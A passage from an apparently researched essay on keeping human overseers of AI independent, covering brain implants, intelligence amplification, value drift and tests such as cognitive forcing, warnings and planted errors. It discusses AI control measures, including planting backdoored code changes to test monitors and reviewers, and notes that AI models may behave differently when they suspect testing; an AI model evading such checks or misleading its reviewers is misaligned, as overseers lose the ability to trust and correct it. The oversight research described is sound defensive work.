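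A copilot that makes the result look right could therefore leave users feeling that they produced it themselves. The analysts in the farming study, who had no implants, made a similar mistake about their recommendations.

Serino and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces*, studied one paralysed person whose implant controlled movements of their own arm. They varied whether the feedback matched the decoded command and found that activity in the motor cortex reflected the person's feeling of control. A decoder might one day use such signals to detect when a user doesn't feel that an action was their own, but a study of one person can't show how reliable this would be.

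The feeling of control is probably a good enough safeguard for simple verdicts, since a reviewer who meant "reject" will notice "accept" on the screen if they look. It is weaker for a paragraph of reasons, because the reviewer may have had only a rough idea of what to say and could adopt the AI's wording as their own.

### Stimulation and decisions

The best evidence that an implant can change decisions comes from deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Surgeons often place the electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a region that helps control movement and seems to delay a choice when the options are close in value.

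In *Hold Your Horses*, Frank, Samanta and colleagues (2007) had Parkinson's patients learn by trial and error how often different symbols were rewarded, then choose between pairs of them. People normally slow down when two symbols are almost equally good. Patients with brain stimulators did so with the stimulators off, but sped up with them on. Medication didn't have this effect, though it made patients worse at learning from bad outcomes.

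Close cases most deserve an overseer's extra time, and a stimulator with this effect would shorten that time. Average speed might hardly change, so a manager could miss the effect. But the patients had Parkinson's disease and were choosing between symbols, so the experiment doesn't show that they would rush a decision with serious consequences.

Whether stimulation changes people's personalities is more disputed. In 2004, Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose stimulator relieved severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic. Doctors judged him able to make decisions about his treatment only when the stimulator was off, which left him bedridden. In that state, he chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors were able to rely on his judgment without stimulation because they could turn the stimulator off.

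In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argued that ethicists' large debate over whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality was based on very little evidence. They reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found many reports of single cases but few studies that had collected data on personality changes. They still considered the changes patients describe an important ethical concern.

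The causes of these changes are also hard to separate. Parkinson's disease can itself affect mood and motivation, doctors often reduce medication after surgery, and someone who can suddenly move again may start to live differently. Relatives may think the patient has changed, while the patient feels restored. Researchers could test value-faithfulness with the stimulator on and off, much as in a drug trial. But symptoms return when it is off, so the patient's judgment without stimulation isn't a neutral standard either.

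### The claim that a faster link would keep people in control

Fortune reports that Musk has said people will have to merge with machines to keep up with AI. In *The Merge*, Vance describes this hoped-for moment as human and artificial intelligence becoming one. Matt Angle, the head of Paradromics, more modestly calls his company's system a "conduit between human intention and AI" and expects it to help users control AI models more effectively.

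A faster link between brain and computer could plausibly help people oversee AI. People type slowly, and an agent can do a lot of damage while its supervisor is still writing an instruction. With a fast enough interface, one person could direct several agents, correct them more often and explain objections more fully. The interface might also detect doubt that the person hasn't yet put into words. If AI systems get faster and people don't, people may have to hand over decisions they would rather make themselves. For someone who can't speak or type, an implant can make it possible to object.

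Researchers have tried a simple version of steering AI with brain signals. Cavazza (2018), in *A Motivational Model of BCI-Controlled Heuristic Search*, proposes letting a person supervise an AI system through their attitude to the result it is heading for. The interface measures the difference in activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which some researchers link to wanting to approach or avoid something. This signal changes the estimates that a search program uses to decide which options to explore first.

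*BCI Control of Heuristic Search Algorithms*, a 2017 experiment, showed that people could steer a search algorithm on two standard problems through a brain-computer interface that read their enthusiasm. But most participants didn't know the type of problem involved, and they found it hard to feel motivated about such an emotionally neutral task. Even a perfect reading of someone's enthusiasm wouldn't show that they understood the plan.

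Communication also takes up only part of an overseer's time. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes reading an agent's log, 10 minutes thinking and two minutes writing the verdict. An instant brain-computer link would save less than 5% of the total. Someone who spends half the day typing instructions to agents could gain much more, but would at most double their output.

A healthy person may not gain even that much from current implants. Kunz and colleagues hope that inner speech will let interfaces approach the speed of normal speech, but healthy people can already talk to a computer. *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, a neuroscientist's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues in its subtitle that controlling a computer with one's mind is the same as using one's hands. That seems right for judgment, because a reviewer who would approve a dangerous command with a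 mouse would also approve it with an implant, and would do so faster.

A brain-computer link could speed up a reviewer's reading and thinking only if it also carried information into the brain, which Musk hopes future implants will do. This might let people understand things that are now beyond them. No current implant comes close to this, and one that did would raise a harder problem for the reviewer's independence. A reviewer can compare an AI's written argument with the evidence, or set it aside and think again. If the AI's conclusion arrived as a feeling of certainty, the reviewer might not know there was anything to check. If the same AI had also produced the work under review, the reviewer would be likely to repeat its mistakes, even if the AI had become part of the reviewer's own mind, as proponents could argue.

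## Arguments about whether enhanced people would keep their values

Nobody has yet made people far more intelligent, by merging them with machines or in any other way, so no trial has shown what would happen to their values. The evidence consists of arguments, along with studies of people who already differ in intelligence.

### The case for more intelligent overseers

The best-known advocates of human enhancement are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, describes a problem that is partly about oversight. Researchers who can't work out how to align a superintelligence hope that AI will do it for them, but they would have no way to check whether the AI's answer was safe.

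Yudkowsky and Soares compare these researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell the difference between feeling close to making gold and knowing how to make it. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect a plan to work only if it would. Such people would be valuable overseers even if they never solved the problem, because their approval of a solution would be good evidence that it was sound.

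Yudkowsky and Soares see no major "human alignment" problem in making people modestly smarter, because such people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. An AI trained to sound human, by contrast, might have very different motives. Their page for potential collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of telling a kind person from a somewhat sociopathic one.

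This argument depends largely on the comparison with AI. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that alien motives are a concern, but he worries less about them than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially in AI systems of intermediate ability. If an AI can be safe without human-like motives, being human is less of an advantage.

The argument also depends on the enhancement being modest. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on intelligence amplification, sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above average intelligence, or an IQ of about 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, and roughly a hundred billion people have ever been born. Today's most intelligent people mostly have ordinary human motives, but there is nobody at Benson-Tilsen's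 target whose motives could be studied.

### Whether more intelligence would lower the risk

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025), Benson-Tilsen asks whether human intelligence amplification (HIA) would make extinction from AI less likely. He begins with the *reversal test*. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would lower the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so more intelligence would probably help.

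His more detailed argument is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Developers can build powerful AI by trial and error, but if a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, they have to get alignment right the first time, which takes foresight. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps reckless development.

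Benson-Tilsen also expects that AI developers would find the danger harder to ignore if they were more intelligent. People easily dismiss a threat that seems abstract, but how abstract it seems depends on how well they understand it. For example, people can't see HIV, but those who know how it spreads will pull away from a used needle.

In January 2026 he collected the opposing arguments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, though he doesn't believe all of them. One is that researchers looking for new ways to build AI also need difficult ideas, and can make better use of extra talent than alignment researchers because they can run experiments and see what works. Alignment researchers often can't study the systems that worry them most. Another argument is that raising IQ might make people more capable without making them wiser, like giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control.

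A reader of the second post pointed out that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risks of AI. This is some evidence that intelligence doesn't lead people to the most important problems, though it assumes that AI risk is one of them. Some of these people may have considered the risks and disagreed that they are so important.

The reversal test doesn't settle the question either. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges in the second post that laws and social norms have adapted to people as they are, so the present level of intelligence could be safer than a sudden jump to a higher one.

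### Who would oversee the enhanced

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly and they work in a well-designed institution.

Benson-Tilsen assumes instead that amplification would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be unfair and probably unworkable. He argues that wide access would also be safer, since the majority could restrain a minority that misused its abilities. These positions are compatible, because an institution could hire only altruistic people even if anyone could have an enhanced child. But it couldn't stop less altruistic enhanced people from working elsewhere.

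The first enhanced people might also form a close community. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that they could make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another, while everyone else trusted them too much. A panel of such people, like a panel of similar AI models, could agree because its members shared the same mistakes, so its unanimous approval would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

Ordinary people would then have to judge the work of more capable minds, which is the problem enhancement was meant to solve. Unlike people judging an AI, though, they could look at decades of someone's conduct and talk to friends and former colleagues. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about enhancement through brain implants, suggests choosing people who have kept promises that required real sacrifice when they expected no reward. That seems a better test than an interview,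 which a clever and selfish candidate could prepare for. But it tests how someone behaved before the enhancement, and people enhanced before birth would have no such record.

### The time it would take

Benson-Tilsen thinks only genetic changes made before birth are likely to produce very large gains. He dismisses drugs and today's brain implants as too weak. Editing the genes of adults' brain cells, by his optimistic estimate, would produce gains of at most two or three standard deviations.

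His estimate for the genetic route starts from a score that explains about 12% of the variation in IQ between people. Raising the score by one standard deviation raises IQ by the square root of that share, or about a third of a standard deviation. If laboratory methods could raise the score by ten standard deviations, IQ would rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That would be an enormous gain, but it would take a child of average parents less than halfway to the target. Scientists also don't yet know how to give a cell with so many changes the chemical markings it needs to develop into a healthy baby.

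In the discussion of his second post, Benson-Tilsen argues that several hundred million dollars might make the technology ready in five or ten years. But a commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) points out that the children would need another 20 to 25 years to become working researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept this objection. They say that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment, and that the plan makes sense only if governments first stop the race to superintelligence.

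### Intelligence and one-sided reasoning

Enhanced overseers would be less useful if they used their intelligence mainly to defend what they already believed. Psychologists use the term *myside bias* for the tendency to favour one's own side when looking for or weighing evidence. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013), a review of the research, found that this bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one type of study, people listing arguments about an issue tended to give more for their own position than against it, and those with greater cognitive ability were no more even-handed.

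A well-known experiment suggested something worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave Americans a table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people saw results about a skin cream and others about gun control. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of this kind of problem:

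| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so the cities with gun control did better. At a glance, gun control looks bad because crime rose in 223 cities with it and only 107 without it.

People who were good with numbers were better at interpreting the data about a skin cream. With the data about gun control, they did better only when the correct answer fit their political views, so the most numerate people disagreed the most along political lines. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their reasoning ability selectively, to reach the answer their political group favours.

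The finding has not held up well. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication, in Australia, six papers that failed to replicate it and three with mixed results. Kahan had argued that such failures might come from small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore tested 2,355 people from a representative American panel, about twice as many as in the original study, on gun control and four other divisive topics.

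People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved accuracy almost equally whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the bias appeared smaller among more numerate people, though that difference could be chance. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* (2024) found that more numerate people were more even-handed in judging two invented studies, but its test of whether numeracy changed how far people leaned towards their own side was inconclusive.

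Together, these studies give little reason to fear that intelligence makes people more biased, or to expect that it removes their bias. Any bias that remains could still matter for oversight. In an invented example, one reviewer is right 55% of the time when the right answer suits her side and 45% of the time when it doesn't. A more able reviewer has the same ten-point gap but is right 90% and 80% of the time. If both see equal numbers of each kind of case, 55% of the first reviewer's mistakes favour her own side, compared with two-thirds of the second's. The second makes far fewer mistakes, but a panel of able reviewers with the same politics would tend to make them in the same direction.

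All of this research compares people within the ordinary range. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the ability to catch oneself rationalising appears only in people well beyond that range. That may be true, but the trend among ordinary people doesn't support it.

### How values could change

*Value drift* is a gradual change in what a person cares about, in a direction the person would not have chosen. The danger depends on the method of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen considers it greatest for brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy on a computer. The deeper brain structures that matter most for motivation are harder to model because their biology varies more, so engineers would probably fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work.

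Other methods start from a working human brain, but a brain with the same architecture can still have different values. A single dose of an antidepressant changed how much money people would give up to spare a stranger pain. Someone enhanced before birth would have no earlier values to drift from, so their values would depend partly on their upbringing. In the second post, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use the technology might be unusually willing to ignore social norms, and might pass that attitude on to their children.

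Values can also change through argument. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that people hold many of their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors reproduce, which is no reason to think them true. Anyone who accepted these arguments would have reason to change their values drastically. Dale and Saad worry that an AI might accept them and become misaligned, but a very intelligent person might accept them too. Most people who hear such an argument can't refute it but keep loving their children anyway, while someone more confident in their own reasoning might change their values.

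Machine-learning systems often work well on familiar inputs and fail on unfamiliar ones, and the cryptographer Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. He suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small range of situations and badly outside it. AI could push people out of that range by giving them great power too quickly, offering temptations they can't resist or producing moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Even an AI that was trying to help could do this.

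One researcher replied that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the ones they evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but noted that both can be wrong in the same direction. He doubted that this check would hold against an AI much better at persuasion than any human.

An enhanced overseer would probably be better at finding flaws in arguments. But they would also have new abilities, unusual power and few people to compare themselves with, which would put them in less familiar situations. Leaving people as they are doesn't avoid the problem, since AI will put unenhanced overseers in unfamiliar situations too.

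*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more hopeful. It argues that people can observe and guide their own minds far better than a laboratory can guide an AI's, and that greater intelligence would improve this ability. But its own examples show how limited the ability is now. People with depression want to enjoy things again but can't make themselves do so, and one patient with a brain electrode neglected all her obligations so that she could keep stimulating herself.

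### Whether changed values are worse values

Some changes of values are improvements. A person who stops caring about a "puppy" on learning that it is a robot without feelings has corrected a mistake. Yudkowsky's idea of *coherent extrapolated volition* extends this to humanity as a whole. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. If that is the right standard, enhancement could bring overseers closer to it. (HCH tries to get there by multiplying a person instead of changing one.)

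Carlsmith doubts that there is a single such standard. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Deciding whether the ideal version of this person has read it therefore requires a value judgment, which more facts won't settle. The order of experiences could matter too, so two equally well-informed versions of the same person might end up wanting different things.

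People's current preferences about how to be improved may not settle this, because those preferences conflict and could be mistaken. Asking which process their improved selves would choose is circular. Carlsmith points out that this test is also too easy to pass, because a process that brainwashed someone into wanting only paperclips could also make them approve of the process.

An enhanced overseer's own testimony is weak evidence of whether their values are still good. People who take a drug can reconsider their judgments once it wears off. But someone with permanently greater intelligence might sincerely call their old values childish, and would probably do so whether their values had improved or gone astray. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests leaving behind an earlier version of oneself with the power to undo each change. That could work for an emulated brain,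 but not for a person altered before birth.

Carlsmith still thinks some choices would be mistakes. Hardly any plausible improved version of him would want to torture cats, so he can be confident that torturing them would be wrong by his own values, even if those versions disagree about much else. On other questions, he thinks people have to choose which advisers to trust, including their own hypothetical selves.

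Part of the problem is easier because an overseer usually acts for other people. Suppose enhanced overseers approved an AI's plan to replace most farmland with something they considered far more valuable than food or wildlife but couldn't explain to anyone else. Everyone might want this after enough reflection, but the overseers would still be imposing values that the people they represent had never accepted. They could instead argue for the plan, and those people could refuse it.

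### Whether a trusted AI is part of the thinker

Some philosophers would object to treating aids as outside influences. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the *extended mind* thesis, which holds that an object outside the head can be part of a person's mind if it does the same job as something inside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, just as another visitor would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked.

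Clark and Chalmers count only some of the things people consult as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can find what he needs easily and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary.

An AI assistant on an overseer's phone could meet the first three conditions, but it would usually fail the fourth because it produces answers the overseer has never considered. It also differs from the notebook because a company controls it. If someone secretly rewrote Otto's notebook overnight, he would wake up with false beliefs, and on Clark and Chalmers' view the forger would have tampered with his mind. A company that updates an AI model can change how thousands of overseers judge a case, perhaps without telling them.

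The company that supplies an overseer's AI assistant can change it overnight. People's memories also change overnight and are still considered their own, but no company decides how they change. An update to the assistant alters the overseer if the assistant is part of the overseer's mind, or replaces the overseer's adviser if it is separate. In either case, a developer that supplies both the assistant and the AI under review influences both the overseer's judgment and the AI being judged.

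An overseer could reduce that influence by running a fixed copy of a model on their own computer, which would be more like Otto's notebook. Automatic trust would still be a problem. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook is part of the reason for counting it as part of his mind, but an overseer who trusted a model in the same way while checking an AI's work would be showing something close to automation bias. Otto can trust his notebook safely because he wrote it himself and a mistake in it is likely, at worst, to lead him to the wrong street.

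## Tests of ways to keep an overseer's judgment independent

Organisations can try to stop reviewers from trusting an AI tool automatically. Some measures change what the tool shows, for example by having it quote evidence without giving a verdict. Others change how reviewers work, or test them without notice. Aviation and medicine have used several of these measures for decades, but researchers have tried few of them on people who check AI systems.

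### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of it for AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. Some people saw these at once, with an explanation. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or record their own answer.

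| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Advice shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI's advice was wrong. It made no real difference to overall accuracy, so people probably did a little worse when the AI was right. For an overseer, that loss is worth the better accuracy when the AI is wrong. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that recording an answer first works better than waiting 30 seconds.

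Later results are mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions a 373-person experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of forcing all failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations.

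*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test for oversight. In it, 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its advice was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and was always wrong in the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the advice before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

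The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and answering first did not prevent this. In the last block, the group that answered first was right 52% of the time and the other group 65%. With 24 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.09 in a simple comparison), so the trial is better evidence that making physicians answer first didn't help than that it did harm.

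Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. The physicians who gave their own answers first became less confident in them as the AI deteriorated, although those answers were no less accurate than before. They seem to have taken their disagreements with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. A real AI system would rarely fail this fast or completely, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice.

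The first answers could still have exposed the fault if someone had compared them with the AI's. Suppose they were right 75% of the time throughout and their errors were unrelated to the AI's. They would have matched the AI's advice in 70% of cases in the first block, 55% in the second, 50% in the third and 25% in the last. No single physician could have detected this decline from ten cases, but a hospital that pooled the 240 first answers in each block would almost certainly have noticed it. Recording an answer first may therefore be more useful for monitoring the AI than for changing the reviewer's mind.

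*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used online workers' first answers to measure how often they then adopted an AI's recommendation. The workers could tell that the employer was tracking this. Such tracking does harm if it leads people to ignore good advice in order to look independent.

### Warnings

Warnings are easy to give, and they should work by making people check the advice instead of assuming it is right. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 samples and got ten wrong, always those with one mix of colours. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI, which showed whether they had absorbed its bias.

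| Experiment | Group | Errors on that mix, with AI | Errors on that mix, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told that 80% of the advice was right | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning that AI can be wrong or biased | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | The same general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
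| 3 | Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, warnings roughly halved the errors. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and both groups made about eight times as many errors as people who worked alone.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment still protected people afterwards, because the warned group's later errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had never had the AI, while the unwarned group's did. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups' errors (15% and 24%) was not significant either. The first experiment is similarly weak evidence that the wording matters, because it found no significant difference between telling people that 20% of the advice was wrong and telling them that 80% was right.

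People also followed the AI's mistakes even though they knew it made some. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who had the AI said they had noticed errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They needed to know which samples it got wrong. A warning about the AI's specific weakness might help more, but an organisation can write one only after finding that weakness.

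### Planted errors

An organisation can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors in their ordinary work. If a reviewer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%.

Airports have for years used software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener is supposed to press a button on seeing the threat, and then learns at once whether it was planted. Planting also makes threats less rare, which helps because people are worse at spotting things they almost never see.

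Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years to find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. About 100 per person were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. For decisions with consequences, such as sending someone for retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took between 159 and 324 images per person, depending on the period.

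The study also compared these scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the planted images, so a score on planted images can overstate how many real items a screener would catch.

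One reason is that the planted images can look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third showed a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for these signs instead of for weapons. They may also come to recognise individual images. Scores at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the data don't separate improved skill from familiarity with the images. The remedy is to keep changing the test. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US airport security agency, explains that once officers consistently discover the testers' methods, the testers start again with harder ones.

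Planted errors also give reviewers prompt feedback on the right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they received such feedback. Without it, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way, but apparently not the staff who serve as human reviewers. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) say in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that nobody has run or publicly shared a comparable test of those reviewers. Anthropic planted dangerous commands in its study of permission requests, but it tested paid outsiders, not staff.

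Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the work of a company's AI agents and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. If those 50 were chosen at random, a flagged flaw would have a one in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. A test that gave flaws directly to reviewers would measure their skill but miss the much larger problem that people never see most flagged transcripts.

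Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how well detection works in practice, because people and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The company also has to keep a list of what it planted so that it can remove any backdoor nobody found.

### Required practice

Practice rules are meant to preserve the skill a reviewer would need if the AI tool failed or misled them. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe examples from aviation and nuclear power. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, citing a rise in handling errors. US nuclear rules are stricter. A licensed reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter, and anyone who falls short must do 40 hours under supervision before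 resuming. Operators also take a yearly test and rehearse rare emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

There is some evidence that practice matters. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. But the study did not randomly assign pilots to fly more, and Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates the effect of practice on later unaided checking. The aviation policy was also hard to evaluate. Government auditors found in 2016 that the regulator was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

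Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why organisations may let staff stop practising even when they foresee the loss of skill. The better an automated checker is, the less a skilled person adds while it works, so paying for practice looks less worthwhile. In their simulation, replacing a modest checker with an excellent one raised the share of errors caught from 87% to 99%, but the organisation with the excellent checker stopped routine practice. When the checker failed, that organisation's staff caught 22% of errors at first, compared with 75% in the organisation with the modest checker. These figures depend on invented costs and rates of forgetting.

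Retraining that starts after a failure comes too late to help with the first decisions. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and new training takes four months to work, they have to start about 37% above the level they need (1/0.9³ = 1.37) to stay good enough until then.

### Blind second readings

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second often does not know the first's opinion. Double reading generally finds somewhat more cancers than single reading. Its effect on false alarms depends on how the programme settles disagreements.

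With AI, the second reader also needs to work without seeing the assistant's output. When using the assistant, the illustrative reviewer from the break-even calculation misses 80% of the errors it endorses and 5% of those it flags. Working alone, the same reviewer misses 40% of errors. Suppose the assistant endorses 70 of 100 errors, and an objection from either reader stops an error. If two readers both use the assistant and are otherwise independent, they miss about 45 errors. If one of them works without it, they miss about 23. Real readers would miss more in both arrangements, because they find the same cases hard.

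### Varying which side the assistant favours

None of these methods measures influence on decisions that have no right answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations can change how readily people give one verdict rather than the other without affecting their accuracy, and that experts are just as susceptible.

An organisation could test for such influence by adapting the farming study's coin flip. For each suitable case, the software would randomly choose which of two acceptable options the assistant favours. If reviewers choose option A in 70% of the cases where the assistant favours A and in 40% of those where it favours B, the difference of 30 percentage points measures their deferral. Because the software randomises each case separately for every reviewer, a reviewer's general preference for A raises both percentages and cancels out in the difference.

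When choices split fairly evenly, the margin of error is roughly 2/√n, where n is the number of decisions. That is 20 percentage points for 100 decisions, 10 for 400 and 5 for 1,600. An effect as large as the 72 points in the farming study would be obvious within a few dozen decisions, but having an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect takes nearly 800. A department could collect that many in a few weeks, but few individual reviewers could, so the audit is better for assessing teams than for ranking employees. Reviewers also differ in how much they defer, so a result from three people may not hold for the rest.

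A coin flip could end up deciding someone's loan or treatment, so the safest material is closed cases that reviewers judge again for the audit. In live work, the organisation should use only choices where it would accept either option, and the assistant should argue honestly and never hide a serious objection. Staff should know that the assistant's preferences sometimes vary, even if they don't know when, and the results shouldn't count against them. Knowing about the variation may make them more careful than usual, so the audit could understate how much they ordinarily defer. The company should also keep these verdicts out of its training data, or it will train the next model partly on the results of coin flips.

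High deferral is not necessarily a fault. An overseer can also defer little without being independent, because the audit can't detect an influence that is the same on both sides, such as an assistant never mentioning a third option.

### Judging a random share of cases unaided

Several of these methods fit together in one routine. Suppose a company's reviewers judge 2,000 AI answers a week with an AI assistant. It could proceed like this:

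1. Software randomly selects 10% of the answers for unaided review and locks the assistant until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Reviewers can't choose which answers these are.
2. The company plants known errors in 2.5% of all the answers, at the same rate in both groups, and removes them before anything reaches a customer.
3. Once the unaided verdict is on record, the assistant opens and the reviewer can revise the decision. Customers then lose little by being in the unaided group, and the revision shows what the assistant changed.
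4. The company compares the two groups' catch rates, false alarms and overall approval rates, using the first verdicts from the unaided group.

This gives five planted errors a week in the unaided group, so it takes 20 weeks to collect 100. Some invented results show how the company might read them:

| Period | Aided catch rate | Unaided catch rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 weeks | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
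| A year later, outcome A | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| A year later, outcome B | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| A year later, outcome C | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Outcome A suggests that reviewers have lost skill and that the assistant hides the loss. In outcome B, reviewers have kept their skill but the assistant now misleads them, perhaps because it shares more mistakes with a newer version of the AI under review. In outcome C, both groups have got worse but the gap between them is the same as in the first period. This could happen if reviewers have come to miss the same errors as the assistant, so the company has to track both rates as well as the gap. Harder planted errors could also explain outcome C. To check for this, some planted errors should be as difficult as the earlier ones, and a few people who have never used the assistant should judge the same cases.

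With 100 planted errors in each period, a fall from 60% to 45% is only just larger than chance would explain. Approval rates give faster results because every case adds data. If reviewers approve 70% of borderline medical answers with the assistant and 50% without it, the assistant probably caused the difference, because the selection was random. Someone still has to decide which rate better reflects the company's policy.

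The unaided group also has to be unaided in practice. A reviewer with a phone could easily cheat on a difficult case, as some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots did.

Comparing aided and unaided verdicts doesn't work when people can't judge the work alone. Suppose reviewers catch 2% of the planted errors in an agent's million-word log by themselves and 70% with an assistant. They clearly need the assistant, but their unaided verdicts are too poor to show whether it is misleading them. The company could instead give a random share of the cases to reviewers who use an assistant from another developer. Differences between the groups would show which verdicts depend on the choice of assistant, though both assistants might miss the same errors. Planted errors can still be used as a test, but only for mistakes that somebody already knows how to make and recognise.
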